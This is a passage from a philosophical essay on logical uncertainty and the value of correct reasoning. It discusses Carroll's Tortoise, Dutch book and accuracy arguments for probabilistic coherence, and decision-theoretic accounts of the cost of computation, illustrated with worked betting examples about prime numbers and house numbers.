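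Taylor supports the second axiom with a small calculation. Suppose the woman owns a faulty calculator that displays "prime" for every number. Let X be "391 is prime", with a probability of 1/2, and let R be "the calculator displays 'prime'". Since R is certain whether X is true or false, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | R) = P(R | X) × P(X) / P(R) = 1 × 1/2 / 1 = 1/2

The display should not change her opinion. If she thought her own mind worked like this calculator, she could not coherently be certain of X on the basis of her mind's report.

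The fourth axiom is weaker because success can be more than an accident without coming from trying. The commenter thought the proof could fail at this axiom or the fifth. A heart pumps blood reliably because evolution favoured hearts that did, and a child who has learned the multiplication tables by rote may produce "391" without trying to get it right. The axiom is more convincing for deliberate work such as checking a long proof, which Taylor herself calls a very clear case, because anyone who stops trying soon starts to skip lines.

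The sixth axiom has a different problem. Many people believe they are trying to be careful when they are not. Their belief is false, but it is not contradictory.

### Provers, cats and thermostats

Commenters on the post tested the thesis against things that seem to get facts right without any norms. One proposed a computer program that proves theorems from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The program produces claims about numbers, none of which contains an "ought". Taylor replied that the program cannot ask where its axioms come from, so it isn't the reflective kind of agent she had in mind, and that a mathematician who trusts its output must follow many norms to make sure it works. Another commenter supported her with the example of a program that prints grammatical sentences at random. Nobody would call that a theorem prover, apparently because it follows no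 norms of reasoning.

A critic answered that the difference between the two programs is a matter of fact, because a mapping under which a program's behaviour matches Peano arithmetic either exists or doesn't, regardless of any "ought". Taylor accepted this but argued that a mathematician's *justified* belief that the program implements the axioms still depends on norms. That claim is significantly narrower than the original thesis, which covered every "is" claim. If a faulty memory chip makes the prover print "391 is prime", the prover is broken only by the standards of the people who built it to prove theorems and who value correct output.

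The same issue arises with cats. Their brains seem to produce useful maps of the world, although cats never worry about what they ought to do. The critic said that one could insist a cat implicitly accepts that its eyes ought to inform it, but that one could say something equally contrived about a rock. Taylor answered that anyone who describes a cat as having beliefs should also describe it as trusting its eyes, since it steers around furniture by sight. This is true if trusting one's eyes only means using them, but it doesn't follow that the cat has an opinion about what its eyes are for. Davidson would have avoided the argument by denying that cats have beliefs, since they do not talk to anyone.

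Much depends on what "ought" means. Taylor says that in her usage an agent believes it should do something exactly when it has a set point for doing it, so the norm is an internal motivation rather than an external command. The critic suggested replacing "ought" with "set point" throughout. The claim that Fermat's last theorem means nothing without oughts would then say that it means nothing without set points. He found this interesting and quite possibly true, but unproved. Taylor pointed out that a reader of the theorem must keep interpreting "+" as addition and keep the statement in memory, and she thought each required a set point. He replied that a mind might do both by some other mechanism. Even if she is right, a thermostat has a set point and values nothing, so an agent could need hundreds of set points to do arithmetic and still not want, in the ordinary sense, to be right about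 it.

Taylor's requirement may depend mostly on the agent being "reflective", meaning that it has opinions about its own beliefs. She requires an agent to believe that each of its claims came from something that systematically produces true ones. Her critic thought that people often fail to meet this requirement and still have mostly accurate beliefs. When she called it a demand of coherence, he answered that it is one only for an agent that must have opinions about its own beliefs, and that requiring such opinions is similar to requiring logical omniscience. The calculation with the faulty calculator supports him, because it shows that the woman cannot coherently think her mind is unreliable while remaining certain of what it reports, but it does not apply to her if she has never considered whether her mind is reliable.

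An agent that does consider it may find the requirement hard to satisfy. *Reflective Bayesianism* notes that an axiomatic system such as set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. An agent that accepted only what it could prove from such axioms would never accept that its method was consistent, let alone that it led systematically to the truth. Taylor requires only belief, not proof, so a reflective agent can still satisfy her, but it must then trust its own reasoning beyond what that reasoning can establish.

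Taylor also considers an agent who admits that *somebody* must follow the norms but hopes to be the exception. Her example is a mathematics professor who is tempted to plant false theorems in journals. She argues that if other mathematicians make decisions the same way, the professor's fraud is evidence that they have committed fraud too, and therefore that much of what the professor has learned from them is false. A commenter found it contrived to assume that mathematicians decide so similarly. He added that, as far as he could tell, mathematics has less fraud than other fields. If this reasoning were the main thing restraining mathematicians, one would expect more, because anyone can check a proof and the field can recover from its errors.

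### The Tortoise's notebook

Taylor's reflective agent *accepts* that it ought to reason well. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895, the mathematician and logician Lewis Carroll gives a reason to doubt that accepting anything could be what makes an agent reason. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction with the same title, report that nobody responded to the dialogue in print during Carroll's lifetime, although an earlier puzzle of his had drawn immediate replies from logicians. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

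The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

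(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C at once, and Achilles enters it in his notebook. Surely it must now accept Z? The Tortoise asks why. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C, and the Tortoise observes that this is a further claim, which somebody might fail to see:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D as well but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that logic would now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise is happy to have this written down too, as E, which says that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

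Every line in the notebook is true, and the Tortoise accepts them all. But each new line becomes another premise, so the Tortoise can still ask whether Z follows from the longer list. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual diagnosis, which is that Achilles needed modus ponens as a rule of inference, one that takes a reasoner from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Achilles kept writing the rule down as another thing to believe, but he needed the Tortoise to use it.

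A betting Tortoise might accept that tickets on composite numbers are worthless, accept that 391 is composite, and still pay $8 for the ticket on 391. Achilles could add any number of conditionals linking these premises to the conclusion that the ticket is worthless, and the Tortoise could go on paying the same price. Davidson's argument implies that, after enough purchases, an observer would have little reason to think the Tortoise believed the ticket was on a composite number or understood "worthless". To believe the premises, an agent must be disposed to draw at least some conclusions from them.

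### Wanting to be logical

Achilles might appeal to what the Tortoise wants. Suppose the Tortoise wants to believe whatever follows from the things it accepts, and admits that Z follows from A and B. It still has to reason, "I want to believe what follows. Z follows. So I will believe Z." That is another argument with two premises, and the Tortoise can accept both and ask why it must draw the conclusion. If Achilles gives it a second desire, to act on the first, he only adds another premise, and the Tortoise can ask the same question again.

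But desires don't usually work as premises. A hungry person reaches for bread without first noting that hunger is a reason to eat. A desire to be logical could likewise cause the Tortoise to conclude Z directly, without starting a regress. But it would do so only because the Tortoise was already built to move from accepting A and B to concluding Z when it had that desire. Something has to take an agent from premises to conclusions without being another thing for it to consider. An agent must therefore follow some rule before it can value a rule for a reason.

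Taylor hints at the same idea in her post. She writes that some of the oughts behind a map of the world must come before the map exists, and she suggests "organize!" as a candidate. She means the directed activity itself, since the written word has no effect without a system that already interprets text. Carroll's dialogue illustrates a similar problem, because the Tortoise has Achilles write down each rule of inference as another premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion.

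A person can, however, value more advanced rules before following them. Someone who already reasons may want to reason better, and so take up long division or probability theory, using simpler rules to learn them.

An agent follows a rule, as I use the term here, if in ordinary conditions it draws the conclusions the rule licenses and corrects its mistakes. It values the rule if it would give something up to keep following it. Suppose someone offers an accountant $1,000 to take a pill that will make his arithmetic unreliable for an hour, on a holiday when he has nothing to add up. An accountant who follows the rules faultlessly all year but doesn't care about them will take the money. One who refuses because he can't bear the thought of getting sums wrong values the rules for their own sake. The mathematician who dropped a carry while computing pi may have valued them just as much, even though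 she broke one. Davidson and Cherniak give reasons to think that a believer must follow some logic, but neither gives a reason to deny that the first accountant has beliefs.

### Whether logic tells anyone what to infer

Logic describes which sentences follow from which. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who wrote about reasoning in the 1980s, questioned whether it supplies any rules for reasoners. One seemingly natural rule is that anyone who believes P, where P implies Q, ought to believe Q. Harman and later writers have raised counterexamples to this rule, which *Ought-Contextualism and Reasoning* groups into four problems.

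An agent that believes P may have good reason not to infer Q, even if P implies Q. It may have strong evidence against Q, in which case it should probably give up P. Q may be too hard to derive, as Fermat's last theorem is for most people who know the rules of arithmetic. Deriving Q may also be pointless. For example, "grass is green" implies "grass is green or Elvis lives on the moon", and a person who tried to derive every such consequence would have no time for anything else.

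The remaining problem is the preface paradox. An author believes each claim in her book but says in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. If the book contains 300 independent claims and she is 99 percent sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So she should doubt the conjunction of all 300, even though it follows from things she believes. Her degrees of belief are coherent, and they would become incoherent if she drew the inference and believed the conjunction with confidence.

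Harman's opponents can weaken the rule, for example by forbidding only believing P while failing to believe Q, which leaves the agent free to drop P. *Ought-Contextualism and Reasoning* defends something closer to the original rule. It treats "ought" as incomplete until we specify which possibilities are open and which standard applies. Given only that the agent believes P and that P implies Q, the agent ought to *infer* Q, and the inference may be a good one even if P was a bad thing to believe. Which possibilities are open also depends on ability. Whether someone ought to dive in after a drowning person depends on whether they can swim. Similarly, nobody ought to infer a digit of pi that they have no time to compute. Whether an agent ought to infer pointless consequences depends on which epistemic standard is relevant.

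This reply preserves a link between logic and reasoning, but it doesn't show that agents must care about logic. Diners ought, by the standards of etiquette, to start with the outermost cutlery, even if they don't care about etiquette. *Ought-Contextualism and Reasoning* treats epistemic standards the same way. Someone who hears how a film ends ought, by those standards, to believe it, even if they had hoped not to find out.

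Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose the bettor believes that 391 is prime and then learns that 17 × 23 = 391. The multiplication is excellent evidence that 391 is not prime, so he should drop his first belief. Doing so makes his beliefs consistent, but the evidence was reason enough to drop it, and he needed no separate reason to be consistent. He could also have restored consistency by rejecting the multiplication, but that would not have improved his beliefs.

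Johnston objects that this assumes all the evidence can be compared on a single scale. She takes an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a smoker resolves to quit for the fourth time. His record suggests that he will fail. But whether he smokes is up to him, and his resolution gives him a different kind of ground for believing that he won't. If nothing determines how to weigh his record against his resolution, he might respond properly to both and end up with inconsistent beliefs. That would undermine Kolodny's explanation of why well-supported beliefs agree, but it would not provide the missing reason to be coherent, since Johnston concludes that such inconsistency can be rational.

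A more direct reply is that a contradiction shows that there is an error, even when the agent cannot tell where it is. Johnston agrees that some inconsistencies need sorting out before one can decide what to do. Kolodny could accept this too. He could say that an agent has reason to investigate a contradiction because it wants true beliefs or good decisions, just as people value smoke alarms because they care about fires. The strength of that reason would then depend on what was at stake.

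Davidson's argument gives a different kind of reason to be coherent, because without some coherence an agent would have no beliefs for evidence to support. But it gives no reason to be more coherent than having beliefs requires. Johnston imagines picking up contradictory beliefs about welding technique from a lecture and never thinking about welding again. Davidson's argument gives her no reason to find out which of them was wrong.

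## Whether illogical prices guarantee a loss

Betting seems to give an agent a reason to be more coherent than it must be just to have beliefs, because incoherent prices can lose it money. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, remarked in the 1920s that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the probability axioms could be offered a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. Their argument is easiest to accept for bets on things like horse races. Bets on logic are more complicated, because whoever takes the agent's money has usually proved something that the agent has not.

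### How a Dutch book works

The argument treats a degree of belief as a price. An agent that is 60 percent sure of something should consider £0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it is true, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Alan, who has a degree of belief of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. A bookmaker sells him a £1 ticket on each claim, for £0.60 and £0.50. Exactly one ticket pays, so Alan spends £1.10 and gets £1 back. He considered each price fair, but he loses £0.10 whether or not all whales are mammals.

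The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this kind for each axiom. For example, an agent might value a $1 ticket on the red horse at $0.30, one on the blue horse at $0.30, and one on "red or blue" at $0.50. The bookmaker sells the agent the two single tickets for $0.60 in total and buys the combined one for $0.50. If either horse wins, the agent collects $1 and pays out $1, and if neither wins, it collects and pays nothing, so it loses $0.10 in every case.

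Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Defenders of the argument conclude that agents ought to obey the axioms.

### Two prices for one fact

Suppose an agent's friend has moved to a street where 70 percent of the houses have odd numbers. The agent knows this but doesn't know which house is the friend's. Consider two claims:

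(A) The house number is odd.

(B) The square of the house number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

The agent gives A a probability of 0.70, because of the street, and guesses 0.40 for B. But A and B are equivalent. Any odd number can be written as 2k + 1, and its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8, and the square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The square of an even number is a multiple of 4, so its remainder is 0 or 4.

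A bettor who knows this proof sells the agent a $1 ticket on A for $0.70 and buys a $1 ticket on B for $0.40.

| House number | Net price paid | Collected on A | Paid out on B | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | $0.30 | $1 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| Even | $0.30 | $0 | $0 | −$0.30 |

The payoffs cancel, and the agent has lost $0.30. The bettor did not need to know anything about the friend or the street.

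Whether the agent has broken an axiom depends on the axiom's wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some versions give probability 1 only to tautologies, which are true because of words like "and", "or" and "not", while others give it to all logical truths or to all necessary truths. The agent's prices satisfy the weakest version, since "and", "or" and "not" do not connect odd numbers with remainders, but the agent still loses $0.30. A theorist who wants to guarantee that obeying the axioms prevents such losses must adopt a stronger version, and so must require the agent to know the equivalence already.

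### What the loss has to do with values

An agent has a reason to look for the proof over thirty cents only if it wants the money. The tickets could pay in apples or hours of help instead, but the bettor has to choose something the agent already wants, because otherwise the agent would not count losing it as a loss. The argument therefore shows at most that logical correctness has instrumental value. It cannot make an agent want correctness for its own sake, and an agent that already does so does not need the argument.

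Some agents do not mind the loss. If the agent is a grandfather and the bettor is his granddaughter, who learned the proof at school that morning, he might gladly pay thirty cents to see her so pleased with herself. His prices are just as incoherent as before, but he is no worse off by his own preferences.

Other agents never meet such a bettor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or take steps to avoid clever bookmakers. Customers who don't know the proof pose little threat, because they have no reason to prefer the combination of bets that loses the agent money. One of them may happen to buy a ticket on A for $0.70 and sell the agent a ticket on B for $0.40, and the agent gains $0.30 whatever the house number is.

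The philosopher Alan Hájek calls a guaranteed gain of this kind a Czech book, and uses it to parody the original argument. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, a possible sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them. He also repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent that valued both tickets at $0.55 would then sell one for $0.70 and buy the other for $0.40, so it could get the sure gain without being incoherent. This answers the parody, but an incoherent agent still loses no money if nobody exploits it. How much effort it should put into protecting itself depends on how likely it is to meet someone who has the proof, and on how much work it would take to find the proof itself.

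### Who has to know the proof

One objection to the argument applies especially to logic. Anyone who has seen how a coin landed can win money from people who haven't. In Mahtani's example, Betty pays £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 if a coin landed heads. She can't see the coin, which landed tails. She is unlucky, but there is nothing wrong with her degree of belief. Similarly, the bettor who takes $0.30 from the agent has a proof that the agent lacks, so the loss may show only that the agent is ignorant.

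Defenders of Dutch book arguments have to say what the bookmaker may know. Mahtani considers an agent who is 50 percent sure in the morning that a cricket match will be cancelled, and 75 percent sure by lunchtime, after storm clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who knew in advance that the agent's confidence would rise could buy a ticket that pays £1 if the match is cancelled for £0.50 and sell it back for £0.75. The bookmaker would be certain to make £0.25, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Mahtani says the bookmaker is usually assumed to know the agent's degrees of belief but nothing else about the world.

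The bettor with the proof seems to respect this limit, since a theorem about odd numbers isn't information about a street. The agent, like the bettor on pi, only had to think, but that is true of every theorem, including those that took mathematicians three centuries to prove. To an agent that hasn't found the proof, an odd number whose square leaves a remainder of 5 looks just as possible as an even house number.

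Whether illogical prices guarantee a loss depends largely on what makes a loss "sure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a sure loss is one that people can foresee, an agent can put a positive price on a necessary falsehood without facing one, as long as nobody has yet refuted the falsehood. Defining a sure loss as one that some mechanical procedure could always detect is problematic, because no procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

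Even much simpler Dutch books can be hard to recognize. A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes *n* tickets that cost $1 each. Each pays $(*n* + 1) if a particular combination of three simple claims holds, such as "*p* and *r* are true and *q* is false". A customer buys them all for $*n*. If the combinations together cover every case, at least one ticket pays, and the seller is certain to lose at least $1. If even one case is uncovered, the customer may lose the whole $*n*. Recognizing a Dutch book here requires checking whether any case is uncovered, which can be as slow as checking a large set of beliefs for consistency. Later models of bounded reasoning therefore require protection only against bettors whose own computing power is limited.

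Mahtani instead lets the bookmaker know facts about the world but hides the meaning of every word except logical ones such as "all" and "not". An agent is incoherent only if it would accept a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the other words. Alan fails this test because he would still pay £1.10 for £1 if "whales" meant pencils and "mammals" meant fish. The agent with the house number passes because, if "odd" meant "greater than 50" and the friend lived at number 52, the ticket on A would pay, the ticket on B would not, and the agent would gain $0.70. Mahtani compares her test with one by Rachael Briggs, which holds meanings fixed and varies the world. If every possible world counts, the house-number agent fails a test of that kind, since no possible world contains an odd number whose square leaves a remainder of 5.

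So Mahtani's test seems to permit ignorance of arithmetic, but only until the agent bets on arithmetic itself. Let T be the axioms and definitions that the proof uses. An agent that is certain of T should be willing to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if T is true, and the bettor can add this ticket to the other two. Under any interpretation that makes T true, A and B are equivalent and the agent loses $0.30. If T is false, the agent loses $1 on the new ticket and can win at most $0.70 on the others, so it still loses at least $0.30. An agent that is certain of its axioms is therefore incoherent on this test too if it gives different prices to claims that those axioms make equivalent.

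An agent that tries too hard to avoid Dutch books can also end up with worse beliefs. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that a mathematical statement is true and must post a price for a bet that pays $1 if it is. An opponent who knows the answer may then buy or sell the bet at that price. If the agent posts $0.70, it loses $0.30 if the statement is true and $0.70 if it is false, which is $0.42 on average by its own estimate. If it posts $1, it loses nothing if the statement is true and $1 if it is false, which averages $0.30, so it expects to lose less by pretending to be certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cases like this, following Kennedy and Chihara, and suggests that the intermediate degree of belief may still be more rational because it reflects the agent's evidence.

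### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, accept that an agent with an intermediate price on a mathematical statement is incoherent. Hacking had wanted to weaken the standard of coherence so that an agent could treat a situation as possible until the agent had worked out that it wasn't. Seidenfeld and his colleagues keep the ordinary standard and measure how far the agent falls short of it. Their measure, the rate of incoherence, compares the guaranteed loss that a bettor can impose on the agent with the size of the bets. Some such comparison is needed because a bettor can double any guaranteed loss by doubling the stakes.

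There are several ways to measure the size of a bet. If we add up the stakes, the agent with the house number loses $0.30 on tickets worth $2, a rate of 0.15. Prices of $0.56 and $0.54 would give a rate of 0.01. When mathematics alone settles a statement, one ticket is enough to guarantee a loss. An agent that prices "the millionth digit of pi is even" at $0.50 is certain to lose $0.50 on a $1 ticket to somebody who knows the digit, so its rate is at least 0.5. Both agents are in the wrong by this measure, but it also lets us say that one of them is improving.

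Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane go on to describe how an incoherent agent can improve by treating a mathematical question as a statistical one. Imagine a figure drawn inside a square. A formula determines exactly what fraction of the square the figure covers, but the agent can't work it out, and thinks that 0.6 and 0.8 are equally likely. The right answer is 0.8. The agent picks 20 points in the square at random and finds that 16 lie inside the figure. By Bayes' rule, this result favours 0.8 by a factor of

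(0.8/0.6)^16 × (0.2/0.4)^4 ≈ 6.2

and the agent's probability for 0.8 rises from 0.50 to about 0.86. Somebody who knew the formula could have won $0.50 from it on a $1 ticket before the experiment, and can win only $0.14 afterwards.

The method requires the agent to know how probable each result would be if each answer were correct. That is easy with random points, but much harder with evidence that mathematicians rely on heavily, such as a half-finished proof or the observation that a similar theorem turned out to be true.

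### Inconsistent valuations

Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Some later defenders of the argument have therefore treated the lost money as a dramatic way to expose a fault the agent would have anyway, which is that it values the same thing at both $0.70 and $0.40. An agent alone on an island would be equally inconsistent, so on this view it doesn't matter whether anybody exploits the agent or whether the agent minds.

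This works well for Alan, who can see just by looking at his two tickets that together they are worth exactly £1. The agent with the house number is more like a shopper who pays $5 for a branded painkiller but wouldn't pay more than $2 for an unbranded one with the same ingredients. His valuations conflict if he has read both labels and thinks that only the ingredients matter, but if he hasn't read them, he is missing a fact about painkillers. To call the agent inconsistent before it knows the proof, one has to assume that tickets with the same payoffs in every possible state are the same object of preference, which is the assumption that caused trouble in Savage's theory.

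If the agent learns the proof and keeps both prices, its valuations also conflict. But if it has finished trading, the conflict causes it no loss, so a defender of this reading has to say that inconsistency is bad in itself, which Kolodny doubts.

### Accuracy instead of money

*Should we agree?* (2022) divides the usual arguments for rules about degrees of belief into pragmatic ones, of which the betting arguments are the best known, and epistemic ones, which appeal to what makes beliefs good as beliefs. The most prominent epistemic argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, concerns accuracy rather than money. According to Dantas's summary in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal* (2023), an agent whose degrees of belief break the axioms is in a position to know that some coherent set is more accurate in every situation the agent considers possible.

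A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between each degree of belief and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. It gives an agent no incentive to pretend to be certain. An agent that is 70 percent sure of a statement expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.70 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

The table compares the agent's degrees of belief about the house number with a coherent alternative that gives 0.55 to both claims.

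| Case | Penalty for 0.70 and 0.40 | Penalty for 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| A and B both false | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Only A true | 0.250 | 0.505 |
| Only B true | 0.850 | 0.505 |

The alternative is more accurate in both possible cases. But if only A were true, which is impossible, the agent's original degrees of belief would be more accurate. An agent that has not found the proof cannot rule out that case, so it cannot know that the alternative is sure to be more accurate. Dantas notes that both the Dutch book argument and Joyce's accuracy argument assume that the agent is in a position to know that the result is guaranteed. The accuracy argument therefore faces the same objection about ignorance as the Dutch book argument.

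The argument also assumes that accuracy is worth having. Dantas uses "veritism" for the view that the basic source of epistemic value is believing truths rather than falsehoods. If veritism is correct, coherence is good because it leads to accuracy, much as coherence was good in the betting argument because it saves money. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can still ask why the argument should matter to them.

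Even an agent that does care about accuracy has to decide what kind it wants. An agent that only wants to avoid error can succeed by having no opinions, so Dantas counts both the truth and the falsehood in an agent's beliefs. His preferred measure subtracts falsehood from truth and divides, roughly, by the total of the two. An alternative measure divides by the number of questions instead. If there are ten questions, an agent that is certain of three true answers and has no opinion on the rest scores almost 1 on the first measure and 0.3 on the second. An agent that gives a probability of 0.8 to the right answer to all ten scores about 0.6 on both. The choice of measure therefore determines whether a few certain beliefs score higher than hedged opinions on every question.

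Dantas tested such measures on two simulated agents exploring a cave that contained gold, pits and a monster. One had coherent degrees of belief and updated them by the standard rule. The other had only outright beliefs, left some questions open, and obeyed neither the probability axioms nor the updating rule. In one test condition, the second agent scored higher on Dantas's preferred measure. This shows that an agent could care about truth, in a reasonable sense, and sometimes do better by being less than fully Bayesian. Dantas does not claim that the result refutes the accuracy argument, which applies only to comparisons between agents with opinions about the same propositions.

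*Against the Truth Norm* argues that agents have no objective duty to believe all and only truths, meaning a duty that doesn't depend on their evidence. This challenges the reply that agents ought to be accurate whether they want to be or not. Suppose a bettor doesn't believe that 391 is composite, though it is. If he ought to believe every truth about his present situation, he ought to believe both that 391 is composite and that he doesn't believe it is. But as soon as he believed the first, the second would be false.

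Perhaps he ought instead to have the beliefs he would have if he were omniscient. But then he ought to believe that he is omniscient, although he can tell that he isn't. He also wouldn't have to believe that there are cats, because he could be omniscient in a world without any. Mathematical truths, however, hold in every possible world, so this duty would still require him to believe all of them, which amounts to logical omniscience.

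*Against the Truth Norm* ends by exploring the idea that accuracy might be valuable even if no one has an objective duty to achieve it. Its objections do not affect duties that depend on evidence. On this view, the agent that gives 0.70 to A and 0.40 to B has less accurate beliefs than it could have had, but it need not have failed in any duty until it has evidence that A and B are equivalent.

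## What correct reasoning is worth when thinking is costly

An agent with incoherent opinions can often improve them by thinking longer, but thinking takes time and sometimes money. Decision theorists evaluate a computation as they would any other act, by weighing the time and money it takes against the chance that it leads to a better choice.

### The price of an answer

The value of a computation is the expected utility of the choice an agent would make after running it, minus the expected utility of the choice the agent would make without it, minus the utility lost by running it.

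Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet that a certain large number is prime. The agent wins $10 if the number is prime and loses $10 if it isn't. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the number being prime, and a dollar again counts as one unit of utility.

accept at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

decline at once: 0

compute, then choose: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In the last line, the agent accepts if the number turns out to be prime and declines if it doesn't. Without computing, its best expected gain is $2, so computing is worthwhile if it costs less than $4. The $4 is the value of avoiding a 40 percent chance of losing $10. An agent that was already 99 percent sure the number was prime should pay no more than ten cents.

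Most computations are less reliable than this one. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the number is prime. If the agent follows the test, it accepts and wins with probability 0.48, accepts and loses with probability 0.08, and otherwise declines. Its expected gain is $4, which is $2 better than accepting at once. If the quick test costs $0.50 and the perfect one costs $3, the agent should use the quick one, because it improves on accepting at once by $1.50 after costs, while the perfect test improves on it by $1.

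A test that is right 58 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would accept the bet whatever the result. Even a result of "not prime" only lowers the agent's probability that the number is prime to about 52 percent. The test would make the agent's beliefs slightly more accurate, but the agent wouldn't earn any more. On this account, correct reasoning has value only where it can change what the agent does.

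### Good's theorem and changing probabilities

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, report that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz credited the British statistician I. J. Good with first bringing the cost of computation into a theory of how one ought to decide. In a 1952 paper, Good wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", as with the quick test above.

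Good later published a proof that free information never hurts in expectation. Whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done without the information. It does something else only if the new information makes another act look better. So its average result, over everything it might learn, is at least as good as it would be without the information. The three tests above fit the theorem because they are worth $4, $2 and nothing before subtracting their costs.

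Information can still hurt in a particular case. The 80 percent test will make the agent turn down a winning bet 12 percent of the time. The theorem applies only when the information is free and the agent will respond to what it learns in the way it now thinks best.

Good's proof concerned observations, such as looking at a coin. To extend it to thinking, we have to let probabilities change without new evidence. Good called such probabilities "dynamic" and discussed them in connection with chess. A player who studies a position for ten minutes may become far more confident that a sacrifice wins, although the position and the rules haven't changed. By the strict standard of coherence, the player's first probability was wrong unless it was 0 or 1. Good proposed reasoning with it anyway until further thought replaced it.

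### Choosing what to compute

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists at Berkeley, turned this idea into a method for machines in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Their program chooses which moves to make in the outside world and also which computations to run, which they called metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes one chapter of the book and lists two situations in which a computation is pointless. The time it takes may outweigh the improvement it brings, or its result may have no chance of changing the choice. In the model Liu describes, the outcome of each move is known, and the machine computes only how good that outcome would be.

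A machine has to decide how far ahead to look when it values a computation. The easiest policy is to value each step as if it were the last one before acting, and to stop when no single step is worth its cost. An agent that does this can stop too early. The agent with the prime number gains nothing from one test that is right 58 percent of the time. But if it runs two such tests with independent errors and both return "not prime", its probability that the number is prime falls to 44 percent and it declines. The two tests together are worth about 29 cents, so running both is worthwhile at ten cents each, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never runs the first.

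*Learning to Select Computations*, a 2018 conference paper, describes a program that learns from practice which computations to perform. The program relies on the fact that the value of further thinking lies between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, which are zero and $4 in this example. It only approximates the best policy, because finding the best selection of computations is itself intractable.

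### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass give the agent a single choice at the start. It picks a program, or more exactly a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The program takes the available information as input and returns an act. Each program also has a complexity on each input, which can stand for its running time, its use of memory, its length, or how hard it is to discover. The agent's utility may depend on that complexity as well as on the payoff. The expected utility of a program M is then the sum, over all states *s* and inputs *t*, of

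Pr(*s*, *t*) × u(*s*, *t*, output of M, complexity of M)

and the agent chooses a program for which this is highest.

In Halpern and Pass's leading example, someone gives an agent a number and asks whether it is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer and loses $1,000 for a wrong one, but can also say "pass" and take $1. They expect many people without a computer to pass on all but the easiest numbers.

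How much arithmetic the best program does depends on how the numbers are chosen. If they are picked at random from those below 2^40 (about a trillion), fewer than 4 percent are prime. A program that answers "not prime" every time, without looking at the number, is right more than 96 percent of the time and earns over $920 on average. If the person setting the questions makes primes and composites equally common, the same program earns nothing on average. The agent then does better with a program that runs whatever tests it can and passes when they are inconclusive, and it has a strong reason to buy a better method. So an agent whose wants stay the same can have very little use for correct reasoning about primes in one environment and a great deal of use for it in another.

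If the agent chooses its program after learning that the number is 391, the best program simply prints "not prime" in one step. But the agent doesn't know that this is the right program. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that comparing methods on a single question makes no sense, because the best output for one question is always the truth. A method has to be judged on a whole class of questions. He suggests fixing a limit on computing resources and then looking for the most accurate method within it.

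MacFie also shows that if methods are judged by their worst result, the safest policy is to give every statement a probability of 1/2, unless a method can solve every problem in the class. This policy always gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. For random numbers below 2^40, always giving "prime" a probability of about 0.04 gets an average score of only 0.036, although the score is over 0.9 whenever the number is prime. An agent that insisted on a guarantee against large errors would have to give up a method that is nearly seven times better on average.

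Mathematicians may one day face the same choice. MacFie quotes a prediction by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who imagined a paper from around 2100 whose abstract claims only that the Goldbach conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. The conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Whether such a probability is enough presumably depends on how much a proof would cost and what the result is for.

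### What half a combination is worth

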